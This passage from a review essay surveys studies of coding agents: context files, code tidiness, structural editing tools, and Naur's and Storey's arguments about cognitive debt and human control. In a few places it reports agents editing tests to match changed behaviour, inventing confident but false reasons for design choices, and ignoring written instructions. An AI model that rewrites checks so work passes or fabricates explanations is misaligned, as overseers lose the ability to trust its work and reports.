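| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. But the experiment was so small that, by Khatri's own calculation, it would have missed even a 30-point improvement 43% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks. The experiment would not have detected an effect the size of the one in the ETH Zurich experiment.

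Khatri's analysis of four failures where the agent nearly succeeded is more informative. In each case, the agent missed something that developers wouldn't write in an AGENTS.md. One task required a program to renew a login before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after the login had failed. Khatri reran two of the four tasks 36 times in total, and the context file never turned a failing task into a passing one. Khatri concludes that agents fail because they lack skill, not project knowledge. Four failures are weak evidence for that, and pull requests that come with tests may rarely depend on knowledge that was never written down, such as what was said in a phone call.

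There are four obvious places to look for the source of the disagreement over cost.

Three of the four agents in the ETH Zurich study did not use Claude, so Khatri can't be right in suggesting that the study picked up effects peculiar to Claude while the January study picked up effects peculiar to Codex. One of those three, Codex with GPT-5.2, was almost the same agent as in January, and it cost 42% more per task with the developers' files.

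The tasks in the January experiment required changes to at most 100 lines in at most five files. The new tasks at ETH Zurich required changes to 119 lines on average, and the largest required 1,973. An instruction to test thoroughly probably creates more work when the change is larger.

Lulla and colleagues kept only instruction files that covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. This left 26 of 89 repositories, from which they drew 10 at random. Gloaguen and colleagues used whatever instruction files the developers had written, which ranged from 24 to about 2,000 words.

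An agent's running time, token use and cost may not rise or fall together. In January the median total token count rose 1.3% even though output tokens fell, and providers charge different prices for input, cached input and output. An agent can also finish sooner because it checked less, which would count as an improvement in a study that didn't test correctness.

The files and the tasks probably matter most. Agents follow many of the instructions in a context file, so the cost should depend on what those instructions are. In one of Khatri's projects, a compiler called opshin, the file includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and attempts with the file took 23% less time. This result comes from a handful of tasks, and Khatri found it only by searching through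 the data afterwards. On another project, with fast tests, context made Claude Code slightly slower. Still, a file could plausibly save money if it warns agents about slow tests, or add to the cost if it tells them to run every test.

### Which kinds of instruction matter

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rule files raised agents' success rate by 13.8 points on a selected part of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Randomly chosen rules helped as much as rules curated by experts, so the improvement did not come from knowledge of the particular project. In tests of individual rules, all the helpful ones were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and all the harmful ones were positive instructions, such as "follow code style".

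The large gap between the 13.8 points and the 2.4 at ETH Zurich partly reflects the selection of tasks. Tasks that an agent always or never solves can't show any effect, so leaving them out makes the same number of extra solutions a larger percentage. The finding about prohibitions is easier to believe, because a prohibition removes work while most positive instructions add some. In Zarzycki's census, prohibitions made up only about 16% of a typical project's instructions.

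In October, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) went further in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* by removing the code. They chose five simple Python libraries, including one that turns web addresses in a text into links. For each library, a model wrote AGENTS.md files with every combination of five kinds of content: an overview, descriptions of functions, implementation details, testing, and steps for rebuilding the library. An agent then had to recreate the library in a folder containing only the file.

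Nearly all of GPT-5.4's libraries compiled, but only 13% passed all of the original tests. None of the libraries from Gemma 4, a smaller model, passed them all. With GPT-5.4, files that included rebuilding steps led to a fully correct library in 13 of 80 cases, compared with 6 of 80 for files with an overview. Files with more kinds of content did not reliably lead to better code. The difference of seven libraries is weak evidence because each file was tried only once, and no team would use a context file this way. But the overview did poorly even here, where the agent had no code to consult.

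### Conventions that the tests don't check

All of these success rates depend on tests, but a team might still reject a change that passes every test. Suppose the shop's agent stores a new price as a decimal number because all the older files do. The discount is correct and the tests pass, but the team now has one more file to convert. An experiment that counts passing tests would give the same score with or without the line about whole cents, although that line is one of the best reasons to have the instruction file.

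*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) reports an experiment on whether Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol follow existing code when the team wants a different convention. The agents had to add to a program in which all six existing examples used the old convention for the format of identification numbers or the structure of the program's replies. Without guidance, they copied the existing code in all 60 trials. When AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md contained a written rule, they adopted the new convention in all 60 trials. In a related test, agents given an example of the new style but no written rule followed it in only 38 of 60 trials.

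This is by far the clearest benefit in any of the experiments, and it concerns information that the agent could not have worked out from the code. It also involves the newest model. The comparisons of success rates include no model newer than GPT-5.5, and the most careful of them, the ETH Zurich experiment, used models from 2025. Newer models may need even less help finding files and running tests, but they still need decisions like this one written down.

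In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (November 2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues compared agents' commits in 268 real repositories with the context files in force at the time. They had a model write a small script to check each instruction, and could test 2,053 instructions this way. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but they always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

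This split is partly due to small samples, since half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer. But among instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86% were still either always or never followed. Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than those about testing, and GitHub's Copilot complied more often than Claude Code.

The scripts were a serious weakness. When one of the researchers checked 94 of them by hand, only 71% tested what the instruction required. Many were too strict, for example requiring a file name that the instruction gave only as an illustration. Others were too lenient and counted commits unrelated to the instruction as compliant. The study also can't show how often agents would have done the same thing without the file.

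Even so, agents never followed 37% of the instructions, far short of their perfect record in the controlled trials. Those trials had a single rule that applied directly to the task. The real files averaged 24 instructions each, some possibly out of date, and real sessions can go on for much longer. Session length seems to matter. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* that in McMillan's experiments, the format and placement of instructions made little difference, but compliance declined as the interaction went on.

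An agent can also follow some instructions without changing the code. If the shop's file asks the agent to run a linter before finishing, the code looks the same whether the agent ran the linter and found no problems or never ran it.

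## Experiments on whether tidier code helps agents

Besides writing context files that describe a codebase, teams can restructure the code itself to suit agents, which takes far more work. In the experiments so far, tidier code has made strong agents somewhat cheaper to run but not noticeably more likely to succeed.

### The usual advice

Much of the advice comes from developers who watched an agent struggle. *Stop Writing Code for Humans* (Houston, 2025) describes how mycoder, a coding agent Houston was building, got lost in its own code, even though people considered that code well organized. Houston's remedies include stricter types, flatter folders and more consistent names. *Agent-Ready Repository Architecture* (2026), a guide for Codex users, recommends keeping files small and putting tests in the same folder as the code they check.

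| Advice | What it could mean in the shop | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit types | Declare prices as whole cents, so that the compiler rejects a decimal number | Commit counts from one company |
| Small files | Split a 2,000-line billing file into several | A study of code review by agents |
| Fewer layers | Let the invoice code call the discount code directly, not through two other files | One developer's experience |
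| Tests beside the code | Keep the refund tests in the refunds folder | Developers' experience |
| Predictable names | Call a function "calculate_refund", not "proc_r2" | Experiments that changed the names |

Some of these recommendations conflict. Houston would put the login form and its email field, password field and submit button in one file, which means fewer but longer files.

Houston reports that the agent's success on one kind of task rose from about 60% to nearly 100% once the compiler could check the code involved, but doesn't say how many tasks there were. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) gives counts for a company whose codebase mixes Python with TypeScript, which has stricter types. While the company used Claude Opus, 42% of the commits in mostly TypeScript work were fixes, compared with 48% in Python. With a model run on the company's own machines, the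 shares were 63% for TypeScript and 87% for Python. A compiler that reports mistakes immediately would explain this pattern, but the two languages probably did different jobs in the product, and one job may have been harder.

The evidence on names is stronger. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues gave agents the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified but renamed the projects' files, functions and classes, so "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The code behaved the same, but three models solved 6 to 7.4 percentage points fewer tasks and used more than twice as many input tokens.

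That overstates how much good names help an ordinary team, because these projects are famous and the models had very likely seen the original names in training. On 110 newer tasks, GPT-5.4 mini solved 17.3% both with the original code and with a version that had new names and other surface changes, but it used 22% more input tokens on the altered version. Most teams' private code isn't famous either, so this smaller effect is probably the better guide for them.

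### One program, clean and messy

An experiment on tidiness needs two codebases that do the same thing, one tidier than the other. Such pairs don't occur naturally, so Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) had agents create six pairs for *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* Both work at SonarSource, which sells the code checker SonarQube, and they counted code as cleaner if it broke fewer of SonarQube's rules.

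For three pairs, agents started with clean code and made it worse in the way a team without code review might, by copying logic instead of sharing it, merging small functions into large ones and adding dead code. For the other three, agents started with messier code and worked through the problems SonarQube reported. In both cases, they ran the program's tests as they went to check that its behavior hadn't changed.

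The researchers then prepared 33 tasks, describing what the program should do without naming any files. One task, for instance, was to add a label to failed job launches that shows which stage failed. Hidden tests check the result from the outside, as a user would. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted every task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 attempts.

The pass rate was practically the same on cleaner code (91.3%) and messier code (92.1%). On cleaner code, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and it returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret these returns as a sign of uncertainty about an earlier edit.

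The biggest saving they describe came from BCEL, a public Java library that can turn a compiled program into a readable list of instructions. Both versions have about 55,000 lines, but the messier one has 2,711 rule violations and the cleaner one 694. In the messier version, two methods each handle every kind of instruction in a block several hundred lines long. The cleanup agent cut both to a couple of dozen lines that hand the work to about ten helpers with descriptive names.

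The task was to add a note to each listed instruction about its effect on the stack, where Java keeps the values it is working on. The agent had to read through long blocks of code in the messier version, but in the cleaner one it could search for a name and go straight to the right helper. With the cleaner version, it used 35% fewer input tokens, opened 25% fewer files and edited 31% fewer lines. The cleaner version's files were no shorter, and one was longer.

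Cleanup had the opposite effect on a task in Genie, a program that launches computing jobs. The cleanup agent had added helpers around the launch code but left its main logic unchanged. When Claude Code had to set a limit on active jobs, it used 8% more input tokens in the cleaner version because it had more places to look and the main logic was no easier to follow.

Results varied this much across the whole experiment. Outside the six control tasks, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in 16 tasks and more in 11. If cleanliness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 44% of the time. Trivedi and Schmitt give no margin of error for the 7% saving, so the true saving could be quite a bit smaller or larger. The drop in how often the agent returned to files it had edited is more convincing, because it appeared in all six pairs.

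SonarSource has an obvious interest in the result. Its researchers chose the repositories, built both versions and wrote the tasks, as they acknowledge. They also steered the tasks toward the code where the versions differed most, so the saving on a typical task is probably smaller. But nobody told the agent which version it had, and the researchers used the same hidden tests for both. On control tasks, which involved code that was identical in both versions, token counts differed by less than 4%. The researchers also evened out the comments in four pairs to make sure that comments didn't account for the saving. A better pass rate would also have given SonarSource a stronger sales pitch.

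### Code that people find healthy

CodeScene, another company that sells code analysis, rates files from 1 to 10 by how easy they are for a person to follow. Problems such as deeply nested logic and overlong functions lower this rating, called CodeHealth. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, a team from CodeScene and Lund University (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are less likely to break code with a high rating.

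The experiment used 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests, half of them rated 9 or higher. Models had to refactor each program, which means improving its design without changing what it does. The contests' tests showed whether it still worked. Because of the cost, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code (also with Sonnet 4.5) refactored only 1,000 of the programs.

| Model or agent | Broke healthy code | Broke less healthy code |
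|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4 | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The five smaller models were clearly safer on healthy code. The differences for Sonnet and Claude Code could be due to chance, but the experiment included too few programs to rule out an advantage of up to 7 points for Sonnet on healthy code. Claude Code also had less opportunity to break things because it mostly renamed variables and tidied formatting.

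Even for the smaller models, the rating is little help in predicting failures on any one file. Borg and colleagues tried to predict failures from the rating, the file's length and the model's own uncertainty. Their predictions scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These results only weakly support their claim that code quality is "a prerequisite for safe and effective use of AI", and a team with a strong agent would have even less reason to believe it.

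The design does limit CodeScene's influence. The programs and tests come from a public Google DeepMind dataset, Swedish research programmes helped to fund the work, and the team has published its analysis. The choice of contest code is a bigger problem than the sponsor. Contestants write these programs in a hurry and rarely need to maintain them, and few of the 5,000 had a rating below 7. The results could be quite different for a billing system that a company has patched for fifteen years.

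### Long files and inherited faults

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, used real projects. Agents reviewed and corrected 465 pull requests that other agents had written. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards, but the first agents had already started by then. With each of three models, including Sonnet 5, every extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. The agents wrote about as many review comments on healthy code as on unhealthy code, but read less to produce them.

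Most of the difference seems to come from file length. The typical file had 128 lines in the healthy group and 2,146 in the unhealthy group. Once the researchers accounted for length, they could no longer detect an effect of the health rating. They reasonably argue that long files are part of what makes code unhealthy, but a team could measure file length without buying a tool.

This is the best evidence for small files, though the study didn't test the effect of splitting one. After a split, an agent reads less irrelevant code but has to find the right file, and Genie shows that the extra searching can outweigh the benefit of reading less.

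Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who don't sell code analysis tools, found an effect that matters more than tidiness: agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own earlier work instead of the developers' code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, they gave agents sequences of three real changes to Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes once from each starting point.

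The difference came from faults that were already in the code. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's earlier work failed a hidden test for an earlier change. Where it passed all of them, the next agent did as well as it did on the developers' code. None of the six properties that Pan and colleagues measured, including the length and complexity of the earlier change, predicted that the next task would go wrong. This suggests that clumsy code does less harm to the next agent's work than faults do, such as adding the shop's discount without handling refunds.

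Three changes are too few to show what happens to a codebase over years, and half of the projects had fewer than 1,750 lines. Untidy code may cause problems only after more time and in larger codebases.

A team that wants tidier code can ask an agent for it, but is probably better off asking only once. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tracked Codex and Claude Code as they repeatedly tidied the same code. Most of the improvement came in the first pass. Later passes improved quality little, while adding code and making its parts more dependent on one another.

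### Changing the agent's tools instead

In BCEL, the agent saved effort because it could go straight to a named piece of code. A better tool can save some of that effort without changing the codebase.

Agents usually edit code as plain text. To replace a few lines, the model has to reproduce the old ones exactly, and the edit fails if a space is wrong or the same lines occur twice. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with two tools that work on named units of code. An agent can request a whole method of a class by name, or send a new version without quoting the old one. The editing tool finds the method by parsing the file into a syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure, and rejects any edit that would leave the file with invalid syntax.

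Kim and colleagues, who work at Amazon's cloud division, used SWE-bench Verified to test whether tidier code helps agents. GPT-5 solved 67.2% of the tasks, up from 66.0%, and cost 20% less. GPT-5 mini improved by a similar amount and cost 33% less. On one task in the web framework Django, an agent found the right method in 2 steps instead of 21 and finished in 24 steps instead of 54.

GPT-5 nano, the weakest GPT model, benefited most. It went from 19.6% to 40.4%, mainly because with the text tools it had often failed to produce any change. Its costs rose by 41% because it kept working on tasks it would have abandoned before.

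The new tools saved GPT-5 more than twice as much as clean code saved Sonnet 4.6 in SonarSource's experiment. The models, tasks and agents differ too much for a fair comparison, but installing a tool is easier than reorganizing 100,000 lines of code. However, CodeStruct doesn't fix long methods or unclear names. It returns all 300 lines of a 300-line method, and the agent still has to guess that "proc_r2" computes refunds.

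Tools that work with code structure don't always save money, either. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) reports that searching code by complete functions and classes beat searching by arbitrary chunks of text by at least 25 points on refactoring tasks, at almost the same cost per success. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), however, a search tool called CodeGraph raised costs by 8% to 28% in some set-ups. In those set-ups, the agents also kept using their ordinary searches, and CodeGraph's long answers filled their prompts.

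### Whether the same code suits people and agents

Nobody seems to have tested both people and agents on the same clean and messy versions of a program, so any answer has to combine separate pieces of evidence.

Many developers think that the same code suits both agents and people. Logic's *AI Is Forcing Us To Write Good Code* argues that agents need thorough tests, small modules and other long-standing good practices that teams used to skip under time pressure. Houston makes a similar case, despite the title *Stop Writing Code for Humans*, and expects new team members to benefit most. Like an agent at the start of a session, a new team member doesn't know where anything is.

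Some research supports this. *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which explicit types helped 33 people find their way around code. Names also matter to both developers and models. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) found that models could often say what a class was for, such as caching, but tended to recite its steps instead when the names were meaningless. Some developers in LaToza's example made the same mistake with the text editor's cache.

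The structure of a codebase can help or hinder agents and people for different reasons. An agent can search a thousand files in seconds but loses what it has learned when the session ends, whereas a person reads slowly and may remember the code for years.

Once the shop's developer has learned what the refund code does, they can use it for years without thinking about its details. Each new agent session may have to trace the same path through several files, which is why Houston recommends removing files that only pass code along. Removing these layers could save the agent some searching but leave people with more detail to keep in mind. Agents don't always do better with fewer layers, though. OpenAI's team gave its agents strict layers to keep their changes under control.

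Houston also accepts some duplication, so that each part of a project has its own complete settings. In the study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, complicated methods and conditions noticeably increased an agent's token use, but duplication didn't. A person who changes one copy has to remember to change the others. In the shop, for example, the invoice file and the refund file each calculate the price separately. Token counts don't show whether agents are any better than people at remembering the second copy.

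Rewritten libraries are another likely source of conflict. When OpenAI's team had Codex replace part of a public library, the agent gained code it could read and change. A new colleague who had used the public library for years would have to learn the replacement, and couldn't look up other people's questions about it online. If the results on renamed code are a guide, the agent may lose some speed too, because models also work faster with code they have seen before.

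Finally, on style, Houston's *Lean into your Agentic Coder's Mistakes* (2025) suggests treating an agent's wrong guesses as a sign that the code is confusing, and describes reorganizing projects to fit what the agent expected. If an agent looks for the refund code in the wrong folder, a new colleague might well look there too. The shop's developer already knows where the code is, but would have to search for it after a reorganization. If an agent moved it, the developer might not know why.

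## The argument that delegating code costs understanding and control

When an agent reorganizes a project, developers who understood the old version may not know the reasons for the new one. People who worry about this often cite Peter Naur's essay *Programming as Theory Building*. Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, gave it as a lecture in 1984 and published it in 1985. He argues that the main result of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation are secondary.

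### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur called this knowledge a "theory", a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of something can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Even someone working out where to put the furniture in a room may be building a theory, because a theory doesn't have to be abstract.

Naur thought that a programmer's theory goes beyond any documentation in three ways. The developer of the online shop has all three abilities:

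- The developer can connect each part of the code to something in the world. The refund file deals with parcels that customers send back.
- The developer can say why each part is the way it is, such as the line that rounds each item separately.
- When someone asks for a change, the developer can see what it resembles. A discount for regular customers resembles the sale after which the shop refunded too much, so the developer checks the refunds.

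Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. One group of programmers had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer. They received the annotated code, full documentation, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of their major proposals ignored features that the documents discussed at length and relied instead on patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. The first group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without such advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

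His other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the factories had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly had problems that the first group could easily solve.

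Naur also argues that better documents wouldn't have helped, because changing a program well depends on seeing similarities between a new request and what the program already does. He thought nobody can reduce such similarities to rules, any more than they can write rules for recognizing a face or a tune.

That part of Naur's argument is less convincing now. Computers have learned to recognize faces and tunes from examples instead of written rules. So even if nobody can write a program's theory down in full, something other than a person might still have one. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) contradicts Naur directly, arguing that because agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory has to be stored outside them, mainly in code that anyone can run and check. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for well-written prose.

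Neither reply explains why the second compiler group still went wrong when it had both the code and its documentation. But Naur offers two anecdotes rather than a controlled comparison. A modern agent can also reread all the documentation before every change, which few people would do.

Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory broke up, even if it still ran and gave useful results. He wrote that reviving one from its documents alone is "strictly impossible", but then made the milder and more believable claim that revival is costly and likely to produce a theory that doesn't quite fit the code. He advised throwing the old code away and letting the new team solve the problem afresh. Agents have made rewriting much easier, but Naur's advice was meant to have the team solve the problem itself, which doesn't happen if an agent does the rewriting.

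### Storey's three debts

In February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer science professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, applied Naur's idea to AI in a blog post about "cognitive debt". Cognitive debt is the gap between what people understand of their software and what they need to understand to work on it. The name is modelled on technical debt, a metaphor the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992.

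Storey's main example comes from an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software products. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. When Storey discussed the problem with them, she found that nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

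The story is vivid, but it is weak evidence. Storey acknowledges that the code may also have been messy, and she gives no figure for how much of it AI had written. Student projects also broke down halfway through the term before language models existed.

Storey then added a third debt. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Storey assigns each one to a different place, and the shop could have all of them:

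- **Technical debt** is in the code. The refund file recalculates each price instead of looking up what the customer paid, so every new discount requires a change in two files.
- **Cognitive debt** is in people. If the developer leaves, perhaps nobody who remains knows that discounts affect refunds, although anyone could find out by studying the code.
- **Intent debt** is in documents that are missing or out of date. Nobody wrote down that the accountant asked for the rounding, and no amount of studying the code will reveal it.

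In *The Missing Stop Sign* (2026), Storey answers a reader who asked how a project could have intent debt if everyone on the team already knew the reasons. She compares such a project to an unmarked crossroads in rural Ireland, where she grew up. Locals know who has the right of way, so nothing goes wrong until a driver arrives from out of town. A young start-up can work like this for a long time, and so could the shop while its developer was the only one changing the code. New colleagues used to arrive only now and then, but Storey writes that each new Claude session can now be another newcomer without that knowledge.

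The reverse can also happen, when a project has good documents that nobody has absorbed. OpenAI's team keeps a folder of design documents and makes code review optional, so this could happen there without the team noticing.

Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes about AI-assisted programming, uses "comprehension debt" as a synonym for cognitive debt but defines it more broadly. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) describes it as the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it "any human being genuinely understands". Every unread line adds to this debt, whereas a line adds to cognitive debt only if someone needs to understand it. A company that installs a ready-made library for sending email therefore takes on a lot of comprehension debt and almost no cognitive debt. The narrower definition is more useful, because nobody has ever understood all the code they depend on.

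Many developers say they recognize the problem. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), by Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, including Storey, analyzes 76 sources, mostly blog posts and articles by practitioners. The sources describe developers who can't explain code they merged, avoid parts of the system they no longer trust, or find that reviews have become shallow. The researchers don't count how often each complaint appears, because people who write such posts aren't a representative sample of developers. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's post. Many of the writers were responding to her, so far fewer than 76 identified the problem independently.

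### Three losses that share a name

"Cognitive debt" can refer to at least three different losses, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the others.

| What people lose | How it might look in the shop | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of this codebase | The developer forgets that discounts affect refunds | Working in the code, or asking someone who knows it |
| General programming skill | The developer can't trace a bug without an agent | Practice on any codebase |
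| A team's shared knowledge | Two developers each know half of the billing code, and neither knows whom to ask about the rest | Conversation, joint work and reviews that explain reasons |

A skilled programmer who changes jobs has general programming skill but doesn't know the new codebase. Someone who has maintained one system for years with an agent's help may know that system but lack the general skill.

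Tavantzis and colleagues point out that a gap in one person's knowledge does little harm to a team if a colleague can fill it. It becomes a problem when nobody can, or when people lose track of who knows what.

Researchers sometimes conflate these losses. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces one use of "cognitive debt" to an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their text. Storey applies the term to a team's understanding of a system. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) applies the idea to developers and calls the erosion "demonstrated experimentally in AI-assisted writing". An essay experiment may reveal something about effort and memory, but it can't show whether a team still understands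 its system.

### The argument in five steps

Naur, Storey and Osmani each make part of the case that delegating code costs people control. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. People come to understand a program largely by changing it themselves.
2. Agents are taking over that work.
3. People who don't understand a system can't judge it, steer it or repair it.
4. Agents can't fully make up for what people don't understand.
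5. Therefore, people lose control of the system.

### Learning by changing the code

Storey's reason for the first step is that the effort of writing code leaves the writer with at least a partial mental model, even if the code is messy. Naur compared learning a program to learning a musical instrument, where students have to play under a teacher's guidance. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the same point about the operators of industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. If they only hear about it in a classroom, they probably won't understand or remember much of it.

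Storey accepts that developers have always inherited code. They take over systems from people who left years ago, build on libraries they have never opened, and paste in solutions from websites. But Storey says the gap in their understanding can now grow faster and is harder to notice.

A developer who inherited a billing system used to learn it by spending months fixing and extending it. So inherited code shows only that people can do without writing the first version, not that they can do without making the later changes. Somebody had also once understood the inherited system, whereas possibly no one has ever understood code that an agent wrote and other agents reviewed, in which case the program was never alive in Naur's terms.

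The phrase "largely by changing it" still allows for other ways to learn. The shop's developer found out about the refunds by spending an evening on a fault, not by writing the refund code. Developers can learn from reading code, reviewing it and diagnosing faults. But a team that also hands its reviews and faults to agents gives up most of these other ways to learn. Experiments have since measured how much developers learn when AI writes the code for them.

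### How much people hand over

Developers can hand agents only part of the work. Storey borrows a distinction between offloading and surrender from the researchers Shaw and Nave. A developer who lets a linter check formatting is offloading a small, well-defined task. Surrender means accepting an AI's output with hardly any scrutiny. According to Shaw and Nave, surrender also makes people more confident, even when the AI is wrong, which could explain why a team fails to notice what it no longer understands.

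Some developers respond that this is just bad engineering, and that a team with clear specifications, careful reviews and proper documentation wouldn't lose track of its own system. In a follow-up post, Storey agrees in principle but thinks the incentives have changed. When new code takes almost no effort to write, teams have to deliberately hold back to avoid producing it faster than people can absorb it.

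The sources that Tavantzis and colleagues collected suggest various limits on delegation. One developer writes the function names, data types and interfaces, and lets the AI fill in the rest. Another never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, recommends a daily limit on generated code and writing the architecture by hand. Willison agrees with Zechner about the problem but doubts that writing by hand is the best remedy.

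These rules would all slow a team down, and Osmani explains why they are hard to keep. Senior engineers used to review code faster than junior engineers could write it, but a junior engineer with an agent can now produce code faster than a senior engineer can properly check it. The second step is therefore a choice, but deadlines push teams in one direction. OpenAI's team took the extreme option and ruled out handwritten code from the start.

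### Judging, steering and repairing

Judging a change requires knowing more than whether it works. Naur observed that programmers can usually make the same change in many correct ways. Some fit the program's design and others are patches that make the next change harder, and he thought only someone with the theory could tell them apart. In the shop, an agent could pass the tests either by adding the discount in one place that both invoices and refunds use or by copying the calculation into each file.

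Osmani adds that nobody can write a test for a problem that hasn't occurred to them. His example is a list whose items turn completely transparent when a user drags them. Tests are also less reassuring if the agent can edit them. When an agent changes a program's behavior and updates hundreds of tests to match, somebody has to decide whether those updates were right.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no training in software engineering who used Claude Code to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice without reading any of the code. The platform handles scheduling and payroll and helps with note-taking. She approved each plan before the agent carried it out, had a separate agent review the result, tried the change on a private copy and then decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to production data.

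She also told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." When a test was supposed to catch a certain fault, she had the fault recreated to see whether the test failed. The researchers compared her collection of checks with four outside lists of security risks and requirements that hadn't been used to build it, and found that it covered 69 of the 84 items.

The worst problems arose where she couldn't see the result for herself:

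- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report worked out its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so missing checks vanished from the total.
- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

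This case involves one person and one platform, and Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that the platform was secure. But it is a counterexample to the strongest version of the third step. The operator couldn't have written or reviewed the code, but she still decided what went into use. She needed to understand what each check had covered and what a pass did and didn't prove, rather than the code itself. Her veto could help only with problems she could see, and nothing on her screen would have shown that a backup was useless.

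Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the document-software company Notion, distinguishes two reasons to understand code in his July 2026 talk *Understanding is the new bottleneck*. The first is to verify the code, which means deciding whether to approve or reject it. Litt expects people to matter less for this as agents get better at checking their own work, and he welcomes that. The second is to participate in steering the project. A project takes many rounds with an agent, and Litt says people need "a rich set of concepts" to think of what the next round should be.

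Litt's second reason would survive even if agents stopped making mistakes, and it fits Willison's account of getting lost in his own projects.

The concepts may not have to come from the code, though. The shop's owner can propose a loyalty discount without having read any code, and Julien Danjou planned a rewrite in a language he couldn't write. Someone who wants to participate probably needs to know that the shop stores one price per order, that discounts can combine, and that refunds depend on both, but may never need to know which function does the arithmetic.

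One source quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues describes "a ten-minute fix when someone understood the system" turning into "a four-hour forensic investigation when no one does". These figures are illustrative, not measured. Agents can now find and fix many faults without help, so four hours will often be an exaggeration, though it is more realistic when the agent fails too.

### What agents can supply instead

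A developer who doesn't understand how the shop's refunds work can ask an agent, which can trace the code and explain it in a minute. That is better than many teams ever got from their documentation. The fourth step of the argument is weakest on this point, and it gets weaker with each new model.

Storey warns against relying too much on explanations written by agents. If agents write both the code and its documentation, a team may appear to understand the code even though no one has thought it through. That seems right about what people remember, but it isn't a reason to avoid the explanations. A developer who needs to know something only once can look it up and then forget it, as people do with a manual.

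The reasons behind code are harder for an agent to explain. If someone asks why the shop rounds each item separately, an agent might answer that tax rules require it, which sounds plausible but could be false. One source in the review complains that AI will "invent a confident-sounding reason", which is worse than admitting ignorance. In *The Intent Debt* (2026), Osmani calls missing intent the one kind of debt that agents can't reduce for a team. People can solve this by writing down their reasons when they make a decision, and an agent can help by asking for them.

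*Skills for the future software profession* (2026), a paper based on a roundtable, predicts that agents will carry the knowledge of software engineering and people the knowledge of the organization. In the shop, the agent would know how the rounding works, and the developer would know what the accountant wants. Each would have to realize when to consult the other. But an agent tidying the code has no particular reason to ask about one odd line, and a person who has never seen that line can't warn the agent about it.

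### Supervising a machine that is nearly always right

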